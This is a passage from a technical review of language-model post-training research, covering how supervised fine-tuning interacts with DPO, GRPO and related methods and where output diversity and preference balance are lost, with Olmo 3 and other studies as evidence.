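Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, found the opposite pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B to detect security vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. They fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, after another model had filtered out incorrect analyses. They varied SFT from one to five epochs, or passes through the data, then trained the resulting checkpoints further with three methods.

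The three training methods were DPO, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). ORPO adds a term to the SFT loss that raises the odds of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and it doesn't use a reference model. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The main measure was the share of attempts in which the model both found the flaw in a piece of vulnerable code and recognised that the repaired version no longer had it.

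DPO's accuracy rose steadily with more SFT and was 34.9% higher, in relative terms, after five epochs than after one. ORPO's accuracy rose by 14.5%. ORPO was more accurate after one epoch of SFT, but DPO overtook it as SFT continued. The paper's final comparison lists DPO at 16.9% and ORPO at 15.1%. If those figures are from the five-epoch runs, the one-epoch results were about 12.6% and 13.2%.

GRPO behaved differently. It needed some SFT and did much worse without any, but its gains shrank as SFT continued. Starting from five epochs gave 9.1% lower accuracy than starting from three, and the chance of at least one success in eight attempts also fell sharply. In one example, a missing check could have let a program use a null pointer. The GRPO model that started from three epochs of SFT considered that memory allocation might fail and found the flaw, while the model that started from five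 epochs missed it.

The way the researchers built the DPO pairs helps to explain the contrast. They sampled eight answers per prompt from the supervised model and paired correct answers with incorrect ones, so a prompt produced a pair only if its sample contained both kinds. If each answer has a 5% chance of being correct, about 34% of prompts will produce a pair, but with a 15% chance, about 73% will. More SFT may therefore have improved DPO by supplying more preference data. Sampling from the supervised model also yields fewer rejected answers with very low probability under that model, which should weaken the squeezing effect.

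The paper's version of DPO also divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length. For two 1,000-token answers, β = 0.1 then has the same effect as β = 0.0001 in the ordinary loss. With β this low, the reference model's bias has almost no influence on the optimum, so the experiment barely tests whether a supervised model's overconfidence passes through the KL penalty.

The task was also difficult. The original model's accuracy was only 7.5%, so five epochs of SFT may not have been too many. Each piece of code has a known flaw, so greater confidence in the right diagnosis is an improvement. Li and colleagues provide good evidence against a general rule that less SFT is better for DPO, but their results don't show what extra SFT does to divided preferences.

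### Data budgets and small models

The amount of supervised data DPO needs also depends on the task. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) divided a fixed number of examples between SFT and preference training in more than 1,000 training runs. The runs covered summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school-level maths, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. With fewer than 1,000 examples, using all of them for SFT worked best. With larger datasets, giving more of the data to preference training usually worked best.

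Changing how the data is split between SFT and preference optimisation changes both stages at once, so the most informative comparison is one where both stages got more data. On three of the four tasks, a budget of 5,000 examples with 25% for SFT (1,250 SFT and 3,750 preference examples) did about as well as 20,000 examples with 75% for SFT (15,000 and 5,000). The larger budget had twelve times as much SFT data and a third more preference data, so the additional SFT was either useless or harmful to preference optimisation, although the study doesn't show whether confidence was the reason.

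Removing SFT worked poorly, especially in maths. The pretrained model often gave a one-word answer, and preference training alone didn't teach it the required step-by-step format. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT fixed most of this problem and improved maths results by 15–20%. When DPO started directly from the pretrained model, lowering β also helped slightly because it let the model move further from its original style. Raghavendra and colleagues found similar patterns with KTO, a preference method that learns from individual answers labelled good or bad.

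The timing of DPO had almost no effect on accuracy when Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2, a small model, to decide whether two questions had the same meaning (*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*). DPO reached 89.8% accuracy after three epochs of SFT and 90.1% after nine. SFT alone reached 89.9%, and DPO alone 89.5%. Feng and Yang ran each setting once and treated the differences as descriptive.

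The small differences are not surprising. With two possible labels, the loss in the paper is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\log p_{\text{correct}} - \log p_{\text{incorrect}})\big)$$

At β = 1, this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for choosing the correct label. At β = 0.2, which Feng and Yang used, it differs only by a rescaling of the log-odds. It also has no reference model, so a supervised model's preferences can't affect it through the reference margin. The experiment compares two very similar classification losses and provides little evidence about preference collapse.

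### Why repeated samples carry little signal

In on-policy training, the supervised model can also limit later preference optimisation because it generates the answers used for training. If two sampled answers are identical, DPO can't learn from them, because the gradient that raises the probability of one exactly cancels the gradient that lowers the probability of the other.

GRPO has a similar problem. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the signal for answer $i$ is its advantage:

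$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If every answer to a prompt has the same reward, the numerator of each answer's advantage is zero. In practice, training code sets the advantages to zero, so the prompt contributes no reward signal. This happens when the model always succeeds, always fails or keeps giving the same answer.

If the supervised model suggests tea 99% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight samples will contain only tea. That share falls to 43% when the model suggests tea 90% of the time, and to less than 1% at 50%. Most of the groups used to train a concentrated model therefore provide no comparison between tea and coffee.

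When coffee appears, GRPO gives it unusual weight. If coffee gets a reward of 1 and tea gets 0, a single coffee answer in a group of eight has an advantage of about 2.6, while each tea answer has −0.4. This partly makes up for coffee's rarity, but only once the model has sampled a coffee answer.

With a reward model instead of a correct-or-incorrect check, the signal rarely falls to exactly zero. Eight different sentences recommending tea may receive slightly different scores. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies those small differences until they are as large as a real difference between tea and coffee would have been. The model keeps learning, but it learns from differences in wording or from noise in the reward model.

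Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, analysed a simple problem with several equally rewarded good options and one bad option. Without a KL penalty, GRPO and a simpler policy-gradient method both converged on just one good option, because common outcomes had a self-reinforcing advantage like the one Sinha and colleagues described. Dang, Baek and colleagues also proved that adding a KL penalty to the simpler method keeps the good options in their starting proportions.

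As the log-odds rule also implies, reinforcement learning in this simplified setting can't restore a balance between good answers that SFT has removed.

### Averaging early and late checkpoints

Dang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on maths problems for ten epochs. As training continued, accuracy on a single attempt rose, but the chance of at least one success in many attempts peaked early and then declined. By the end, samples for the same problem had converged towards a single line of reasoning.

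Two models with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in how many problems they solve when given several attempts. A model with a 50% chance of solving each of two problems will solve an average of 94% of them within four attempts at each. A model that always solves one and never solves the other will solve 50%, however many attempts it gets. Reinforcement learning learns from the difference between successful and failed attempts at the same problem, which only the first model produces.

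The remedy was to average the parameters of an early checkpoint, $w_0$, and a late one, $w_t$:

$$w_{\text{avg}} = \tfrac{1}{2} w_0 + \tfrac{1}{2} w_t$$

The averaged model combined the late checkpoint's single-attempt accuracy with most of the early checkpoint's variety. Under GRPO, the averaged model improved more steadily than the late checkpoint and reached higher accuracy with less data. Starting from an early checkpoint also worked better than starting from the late one, but not as well as averaging. This suggests that both accuracy and variety matter at the start of reinforcement learning. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because averaging can also improve accuracy.

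### Selective penalties and fixed token weights

Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, tried to keep variety only where several continuations are reasonable. Their method adds a penalty to cross-entropy at positions where the model's top few tokens don't already have most of the probability:

$$-\log p + \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the target token. The penalty pulls $p$ towards 0.5, but the combined loss is still lowest at $p = 1$, so the method slows the approach to certainty without stopping it. The push on the target's logit is $(1-p)^2(1+2p)$, compared with $1-p$ under cross-entropy. At $p = 0.9$, that is 0.028 instead of 0.10.

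The researchers fine-tuned two instruction-trained models on 20,000 examples, then trained them with GRPO on 2,069 maths problems. They averaged accuracy over eight benchmarks. Besides GEM, they tested DFT, which multiplies each token's SFT loss by the probability the current model gives that token.

| SFT loss | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SFT | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | Llama-3.2-3B, SFT | Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO |
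|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.3% | 56.0% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| GEM | 40.9% | 55.5% | 20.6% | 32.7% |
| DFT | 54.2% | 55.4% | 25.4% | 31.0% |
| SED-SFT | 42.3% | 57.2% | 22.0% | 37.7% |

After GRPO, models trained with SED-SFT scored higher than those trained with cross-entropy, by 1.20 points with Qwen and 2.06 with Llama, although they were slightly weaker before GRPO. DFT produced the best supervised models, but they improved least during GRPO. With Llama, DFT's samples were also the most repetitive, with a Self-BLEU of 51.3, compared with 43.1 for cross-entropy.

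However, more variety didn't guarantee better results from later training. GEM, with a Self-BLEU of 38.5, produced more varied samples than cross-entropy but finished behind it with both models. Chen and colleagues argue that GEM encourages variety even at positions where maths requires precision.

The gain from SED-SFT was also sensitive to its settings. Of the six combinations of settings tested with Llama, two did worse than cross-entropy and two beat it by less than 0.1 points. The 2.06-point gain comes from the best combination, and two of the eight benchmarks account for about 60% of it.

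*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. They argue that DFT reinforces itself, because tokens the model already favours get larger weights, become more likely and then get larger weights still. Their method takes the weights from a frozen copy of the model made before SFT. It has two versions. PriFT-prob weights each target token by the frozen copy's probability for it, so only the source of the weights differs from DFT. PriFT-mass drops tokens that rank low in the frozen copy's predictions and weights the rest equally.

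The researchers then trained the resulting models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, before and after DAPO.

| Model | SFT method | Accuracy | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Ordinary SFT | 17.8% → 32.2% | 50.3% → 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DFT | 31.4% → 35.2% | 54.2% → 59.1% |
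| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | PriFT-prob | 31.4% → 38.6% | 63.7% → 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | PriFT-mass | 32.7% → 39.0% | 64.5% → 67.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Ordinary SFT | 23.2% → 42.7% | 55.0% → 70.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DFT | 36.4% → 39.6% | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | PriFT-prob | 36.7% → 46.2% | 63.8% → 70.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | PriFT-mass | 39.2% → 47.7% | 65.6% → 67.6% |

DFT and PriFT-prob had almost the same accuracy before reinforcement learning, for both models. PriFT-prob then gained about twice as much as DFT with the smaller model and three times as much with the larger one. In a separate check on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DFT left a large share of tokens with almost no entropy, while PriFT kept more uncertainty. These results are strong evidence that two supervised models with equal accuracy can benefit very differently from later training.

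Ordinary SFT gained more accuracy than any other method, even though it began with the fewest problems solved within 16 attempts. For the larger model, it finished level with PriFT-prob on that measure. A low score over many attempts can therefore mean that a model lacks variety, or just that it isn't yet accurate. Wang and colleagues show that DFT's particular kind of concentration limits later gains, but they don't show that ordinary SFT prevents a model from improving.

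Clipped SFT also led to better maths results after reinforcement learning. In Zhu and colleagues' maths experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 53.3% on the maths benchmarks after clipped SFT and DAPO, compared with 52.4% when the SFT was ordinary. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 41.8% with clipped SFT and 40.5% with ordinary SFT. Both clipped models had been about one point behind before reinforcement learning. The advantage on tasks outside maths was larger, at 4.2 points for Qwen and 8.8 for Llama, but most or all of it was already present after SFT.

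### From maths to preferences

These results support the idea that a concentrated supervised model can limit on-policy training. They may be only weak evidence about divided preferences, because in maths a model needs several approaches only until it finds one that works. Giving the same answer every time is then a success, but it would be preference collapse if the prompt were "suggest a drink".

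The usual measures reflect this difference. A model that suggests coffee 1% of the time has a 92% chance of suggesting it at least once in 256 attempts. A test that requires only one success would probably count coffee as available, although only about 1% of people who asked once would get that suggestion.

Better exploration could speed up the loss of a minority preference. If a reward model scores tea above coffee, a supervised model with more varied answers gives training more comparisons between the two. The model will then learn to favour tea sooner, unless the KL penalty or another term preserves a balance. The vulnerability study set β, the weight on the KL penalty, to zero for GRPO, so its GRPO results can't show whether the supervised model's overconfidence is inherited through that penalty.

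None of these experiments continued training on a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and none measured whether the final model expressed opinions in the same proportions as people hold them. The table below compares what each study changed and measured.

| Study | Change to the supervised stage or reference | Later method | Outcome measured | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | Stronger reference, same starting model | DPO | Judged quality | Better only with a compatible reference |
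| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Lower learning rate | DPO and SimPO | Judged quality | Better with DPO, mixed with SimPO |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Losses tied to the pretrained model | DPO | Judged quality | Mostly better |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | Clipped updates | DPO | Judged quality | Better |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | Clipped updates | DAPO | Maths and general benchmarks | Better |
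| Li and colleagues, 2026 | More epochs | DPO and ORPO | Vulnerability detection | Better |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Five epochs instead of three | GRPO | Vulnerability detection | Worse |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, 2025 | Smaller share of data for SFT | DPO and KTO | Scores on four tasks | Often better with large budgets, worse with no SFT |
| Feng and Yang, 2026 | Nine epochs instead of three | DPO without a reference model | Classification accuracy | No clear difference |
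| Dang and colleagues, 2025 | Averaged early and late checkpoints | GRPO | Maths accuracy | Better |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Selective penalty on certainty | GRPO | Maths accuracy | Slightly better, sensitive to settings |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Token weights from a frozen model | DAPO | Maths accuracy | Better |

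## Where diversity is lost across the training stages

When developers release a model's intermediate checkpoints, researchers can sample from each one to see at which training stage its answers become alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this with the open 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They measured diversity loss rather than preference collapse, but their results bear on the claim because they followed two supervised models with very different amounts of variety through DPO.

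### The Olmo 3 lineages

Olmo 3's developers trained the same pretrained model in several ways. One of these produced the Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering. Their SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million worked answers from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. After SFT, they were trained with DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, and then with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

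The Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT data had about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, with the reasoning removed. They then went through DPO on about 260,000 pairs and the same kind of reinforcement learning. Six other models, called RL-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. Only the DPO stage could therefore pass on a supervised model's bias through a reference model.

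Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt, with about 500 prompts for most of the 15 tasks. They discarded the written reasoning and compared only the final answers. Their main measure turns each answer into a vector $e_i$ that represents its meaning (an embedding) and averages the distance between all pairs of the $K$ answers:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

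A value of 0 means that all the answers have the same embedding. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers:

$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Here the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities, divided by $K$. If sixteen answers formed two groups of eight, with identical answers within each group and nothing in common between the groups, $V$ would be 2.

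Another measure uses a classifier that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another. A score below 1 means the answers tend to imply each other, and a score above 1 means they tend to contradict each other. The researchers also counted distinct word sequences to measure variety of wording separately from variety of meaning.

### The loss at each stage

The table gives the change in average embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the pretrained model's value. The average row covers all 15 tasks, and the other rows show eight of them.

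| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 |
| News summaries (XSum) | −80 | −6 | +6 | −37 | −44 | 0 |
| Writing programs (HumanEval) | −73 | −7 | +9 | −73 | −4 | 0 |
| Predicting program behaviour (CRUXEval) | −60 | −8 | +6 | −9 | −63 | −3 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 |
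| Algebra (MATH) | −63 | +5 | +1 | −10 | −42 | −9 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −66 | −13 | 0 | −8 | −48 | −12 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 |

The final Think model kept 38% of the pretrained model's diversity, and the final Instruct model kept 34%. The average distance fell from 0.32 to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct, and the effective number of distinct answers fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the diversity on average.

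Some tasks lose much more diversity than others. School maths alone accounts for more than half of Instruct's average diversity loss during reinforcement learning, where a checkable reward favoured one standard way to solve each problem.

### What DPO did to a concentrated model

Think lost much less variety than Instruct during DPO, both in absolute terms and as a share of what each supervised model had. DPO removed about 11% of the Think supervised model's variety and about 37% of the Instruct supervised model's. If an overconfident start made DPO's own narrowing worse, Think should have lost more.

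The pattern also appears within the Instruct lineage. On four tasks, SFT removed no more than 10% of the original variety, and DPO then removed between 46% and 69% of the remainder. On the five tasks where SFT removed more than half, DPO removed between 5% and 34% of the remainder. The tasks differ in other ways, but the same DPO run produced all of these results.

The KL penalty can preserve a concentrated model's lack of variety even if DPO doesn't narrow the model further. Suppose 70% of people prefer tea to another drink, β is 1, and variety is measured as the chance that two answers name different drinks. If the model starts out naming both drinks equally often, the exact solution lowers this chance from 50% to 42%. If it starts out naming tea 99% of the time, the chance falls from 2.0% to 0.9%. The concentrated model loses fewer percentage points because it starts with little variety,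 but it still ends up far more one-sided.

The same rule explains how DPO can increase diversity. If the supervised model starts at 99% coffee, training on the preference for tea moves it slightly towards balance, and the chance that two answers differ rises from 2.0% to 4.5%. DPO raised diversity slightly on three of Think's maths and programming tasks and by 21 points on Instruct's school maths. These increases could come from preference data that favoured answers the supervised model seldom gave, though Karouzos and colleagues didn't test this.

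The final results fit inheritance less well, because the more diverse supervised model didn't produce the more diverse final model. After SFT, the Instruct model was 24 points more diverse than the Think model. Its lead fell to 5 points after DPO, and after reinforcement learning it was 4 points behind. Majority amplification could explain this convergence, because at a small β the starting balance has little effect on how much diversity remains.

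Karouzos and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that DPO's gradients are small when a model has already collapsed because the chosen and rejected answers both lie close to the model's most likely answer. But DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 at the start of training, however concentrated the model is, and the pairs are fixed, so they don't become more alike when the model's own answers do. A simpler possibility is that the measure was already close to the lowest value that fluent answers to the same prompt can have.

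The Think results fit the view that later training rarely restores lost variety. SFT removed 62 points, and reinforcement learning then restored only 4. But more SFT on different data reversed some of the loss.

### What differed between the lineages

Instruct's supervised model started from Think's supervised model, not from the pretrained one. Its 38-point loss at SFT therefore combines a 62-point loss on the reasoning data with a 24-point gain on the broader data that followed. On the median task, the extra SFT recovered 40% of what the Think model had lost.

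The recovery exceeded 80% on algebra, common misconceptions and predicting program behaviour, but was only 13% on contested topics. Variety fell further on instruction following and on WildBench, a collection of difficult requests from real users.

The SFT datasets differed in content as well as in the number of models that wrote them. Instruct's data included calls to external functions and left out the reasoning, and the extra training was another difference. The DPO datasets drew on the same pool of prompts, but Instruct's added longer conversations and pairs that GPT models had judged. No run changed only one of these factors, so Karouzos and colleagues write that the point of collapse varies together with the data. Running DPO on both supervised models with identical pairs would separate the effect of the starting point from that of the preference data.

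They tested directly whether writing out reasoning narrows the answers by making the Think models skip it, using an empty reasoning section. They report that this never recovered diversity and conclude that the collapse lies in the model's parameters. Their scores support this for most tasks but not for summarisation. When the final Think model summarised forum posts, skipping the reasoning doubled the embedding distance from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the pretrained model's 0.353. On the two sets of news articles, the distance rose from about 0.09 to 0.220 and 0.167.

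Quality fell at the same time. On one of the news datasets, the share of summaries that a judge preferred to the reference summary dropped from 98% to 50%. Some of the recovered variety may therefore come from poor summaries.

### Reinforcement learning alone

The RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO, but they are weak evidence that skipping these stages avoids the loss of diversity. Most of them had barely changed from the pretrained model, and a model that has learned little new behaviour will keep most of its diversity. On school maths, the pretrained model was right 56% of the time on a single attempt, the six RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%, and the final Think model 93%. On stories, a judge preferred the RL-Zero models' work to the pretrained model's only about half the time.

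One RL-Zero model did improve with longer training on code, and its average share of correct HumanEval programs rose from 18% to about 67%. The distance between all its programs stayed high, at 0.439, but its correct programs were closer together than the pretrained model's (0.071 versus 0.123).

These models also can't show whether the KL penalty passes on a supervised model's certainty, because they were trained without a supervised stage or a KL penalty.

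### Wrong answers and real narrowing

A model that stops making mistakes will usually become less varied, because there are many ways to be wrong. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance between all answers and then between correct answers only. If $D_a$ and $D_c$ are the two distances, the share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

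$$\frac{D_c^{\text{pretrained}} - D_c^{\text{final}}}{D_a^{\text{pretrained}} - D_a^{\text{final}}}$$

Applying this formula to their scores for the final Instruct model gives the following results.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers | Share of loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
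| School maths | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval programs | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The percentages in the paper's text are somewhat lower for instruction following (83%) and maths (57–64%), and much lower for short programs (38%). The Think model's scores for short programs give 65%, so neither final model matches the published figure. It is less doubtful which tasks rank first and last. Most of the variety lost in HumanEval programs came from programs that didn't work, while most of the variety lost in instruction following came from answers that met the instructions.

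Correct MBPP programs also became more similar in structure. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average structural difference fell from 0.93 in the pretrained model to 0.59 in Think and 0.69 in Instruct. Among correct HumanEval programs, it was 0.59 in the pretrained model and hardly changed in either lineage.

A problem counts towards $D_c$ only if a model solves it at least twice in 16 attempts, so the pretrained model's score comes mainly from easier problems, while the final model's score includes harder ones. If easier problems have fewer possible solutions, $D_c$ understates the pretrained model's diversity and therefore how much diversity the model lost in later training.

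Error removal also can't explain why the Instruct model's answers became less diverse on algebra after DPO. The distance between answers fell from 0.132 to 0.071, but single-attempt accuracy also fell, from 56% to 51%. Both figures fell on geometry too.

When answers lose variety, sampling several and taking the most common one by vote helps less, even on problems with a single correct result. Voting over 16 answers raised the pretrained model's accuracy on school maths by 24 points but the final Think model's by only 0.4, mostly because Think was already right 93% of the time. Algebra gives a fairer comparison, because an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning were each right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model had twice as much variety among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think model.

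This doesn't apply directly to a prompt like "suggest a drink", where neither answer is wrong. Karouzos and colleagues could separate the loss of poor answers from the rest of the lost diversity only on tasks with checkable answers. On the prompts closest to preference collapse, they could measure only the total loss.

### Why studies blame different stages

Earlier studies found that diversity was lost at different stages. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced diversity both among answers to one prompt and across prompts, and O'Mahony and colleagues traced the loss in creative tasks to the reward step. Dang and colleagues later observed a loss of diversity during SFT on maths problems. The teams used different models and tasks, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

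*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) is the closest comparison with the Olmo 3 study because it covers story writing by two older generations of the same model family, OLMo and OLMo 2. The models wrote 50 stories for each of 53 prompts from an online writing forum, and each prompt also had 50 stories written by people. One measure was recall, the share of human stories whose meaning falls within the range covered by the model's stories. SFT and DPO both reduced diversity, but DPO reduced recall much more than SFT did. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had little effect.

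Olmo 3 showed the opposite pattern on prompts from the same forum. SFT removed 49 to 56 points, and DPO removed only 6 to 9. The difference may come from the supervised data, because Olmo 3's SFT began with millions of answers from two reasoning models. But the methods also differed. Peeperkorn and colleagues started each of the 50 stories with the opening words of a different human story, which added variety that SFT couldn't remove. They also sampled at a higher temperature and, for recall, compared the models' stories with people's stories instead of with one another.

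Together, the two studies suggest that no single training method accounts for the loss of diversity. SFT on narrow data can remove most of the diversity. If SFT leaves more of it, DPO can remove it later.

Peeperkorn and colleagues also tried to bring some variety back without retraining. At each step, they combined the aligned model's token probabilities with those of its pretrained version:

$$\gamma \log p_{\text{aligned}} + (1-\gamma)\log p_{\text{pretrained}}$$

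With $\gamma = 0.5$, this method increased the diversity of stories written to the same prompt in four of five models without lowering their measured quality. The method applies only to the smallest set of tokens that has at least 95% of the aligned model's probability. If the aligned model gives "tea" 99% as a one-word answer, the set contains only "tea", and "coffee" is excluded however probable it is under the pretrained model. The method can therefore widen a moderately narrow distribution but can't undo the near-certainty of preference collapse.

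Many studies compare finished models, so they can't show at which training stage diversity is lost. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, with 50 answers per model to each request. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the cause is pretraining data, alignment or something else.

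*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that those similarity scores overstate how much ideas repeat, because two answers to one prompt share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that had different ideas but shared a prompt, 20% to 32% still had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some ideas did repeat. Neither team collected people's answers to the same prompts, so it is unknown how much of this repetition is specific to models.

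They also labelled the ideas directly. When asked for a metaphor about time, 15 models compared it to a river in 80.5% of 750 responses, but the rest included many less common images. Changing the prompt reliably increased measured variety. Like Zhang and colleagues' results with verbalised probabilities, these results show that a model that repeats itself by default can still produce alternatives.

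In a part of the Hivemind study more relevant to divided preferences, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers and compared the average ratings with reward models' scores. The scores matched the ratings noticeably less well when people disagreed about an answer or found several answers about equally good. A reward model may therefore score tea well above coffee even when people like both almost equally. With a small β, preference optimisation would then make the model answer tea almost every time, even if the supervised model was balanced between the two.

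### Varied wording and varied viewpoints

On PRISM, whose prompts include contested topics, both Olmo 3 lineages kept only 22% of the pretrained model's diversity. SFT caused most of the loss even in the Instruct lineage. The effective number of distinct answers fell from 4.6 to 1.6. Embedding distance doesn't measure opinion, so these results aren't strong evidence that opinions disappeared during SFT.

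Suppose a model gives 16 answers to "suggest a drink". Eight recommend tea and eight recommend coffee, all in nearly the same words. If the similarity between a tea answer and a coffee answer is 0.8, the average distance is about 0.11 and the effective number of answers is about 1.4. These scores are close to those of the final models on PRISM, even though the answers are split evenly between the two drinks.

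Counts of word sequences can mislead in the other direction, by overstating the diversity of content. On stories, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that aligned models express similar content in varied words. Part of the rise may come from less repetition within each text, since pretrained models often repeat themselves, which lowers their wording score.

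The contradiction measure comes closer to capturing differences in viewpoint. On PRISM, it fell from 1.09 in the pretrained model to 1.04 in Think and 0.95 in Instruct. Think's answers still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed, while Instruct's leaned towards agreement. These differences are small, and the classifier compares sentences that hold the same position in each answer. In long texts, those sentences may be unrelated, which pushes the score towards 1. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether Think's contradictions reflected different viewpoints or just inconsistency, and they acknowledge that their measures don't identify which perspectives a model has lost.

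Answers can also vary less from one another because each one contains more views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the pretrained Llama 2 7B with its aligned chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, sampling five answers to each. The average answer grew from 37 words to 412, and the overlap in words between answers roughly doubled. The pretrained model mostly answered yes or no, whereas the chat model much more often presented both sides.

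A model shows distributional pluralism when its different answers express different views, and Overton pluralism when a single answer covers the range of reasonable views. Lake and colleagues argue that alignment replaces distributional pluralism with Overton pluralism. On a separate set of 50 open-ended questions, they looked for information that the pretrained model gave and the chat model left out. Most of this information came from answers that GPT-4 rated as unhelpful.

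For tea and coffee, a model of this kind might always reply that both are good choices and explain when each is better. Embedding distance would show almost complete collapse, although the answer would still include coffee drinkers' preference. But it wouldn't show that 70% of people prefer tea, and it wouldn't help a user who wants a single suggestion. GPT-4 also judged both the helpfulness of the answers and how much they covered. If it scores balanced answers higher, it may have rated some views as unhelpful because they were one-sided. Since the study compared only the pretrained and final models, its results don't show whether SFT or RLHF caused the shift.

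*Value Drifts* (2025) gives more direct evidence about the supervised stage by tracking the positions that models take. It reports that SFT brings these positions into line with those in the training data, and that preference optimisation on widely used datasets barely changes them afterwards. The chosen and rejected answers in those datasets differ little in the values they express. Preference optimisation could override the positions set by SFT when it used data built to have a wider gap in values between the chosen and rejected answers.

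This matches the log-odds rule, under which two positions with equal rewards keep the balance they had in the supervised model. That balance may therefore matter most on questions of value, where ordinary preference data often reward qualities other than the position taken, such as clear writing.

A model that always takes one position may still be able to argue the other when a user asks. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested separately which position models took and whether they could argue the other on request. They trained models on questions about everyday decisions in which each of two actions reflects an opposing cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. In the standard runs, every training example favoured the same side. In some RLHF runs, they reversed the preference on 25% or 45% of the training questions. With SFT, the models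 soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics left out of training. DPO and RLHF also made the trained side dominant.

As training continued, the models became worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the other side. The decline was greater at the same number of training steps when the KL penalty was weaker. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested value. Further training on identifying the matching answer alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default answers mostly unchanged.

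When every label favours one side, a model trained on those labels should default to that side. The runs with reversed labels come closer to preference collapse, because their data contain some disagreement. The researchers varied the amount of training, the KL penalty and the labels, but not the starting model's confidence, so the experiment can't show whether overconfidence from SFT makes the defaults more one-sided. It does show that a view can disappear at two levels, from a model's usual answers and from the answers it can give on request. Measuring the variety between ordinary answers doesn't reliably detect either loss.

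Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to control viewpoints without fixing the wording. Developers choose how often each perspective should appear, and training maximises reward while keeping the model close to those shares. A language model classifies each answer by the perspective it expresses. The optimum changes the total probability of each perspective but keeps the relative probabilities of answers within it. For example, developers could set targets of 70% for tea and 30% for coffee, while the reward determines the balance between different ways of recommending tea.
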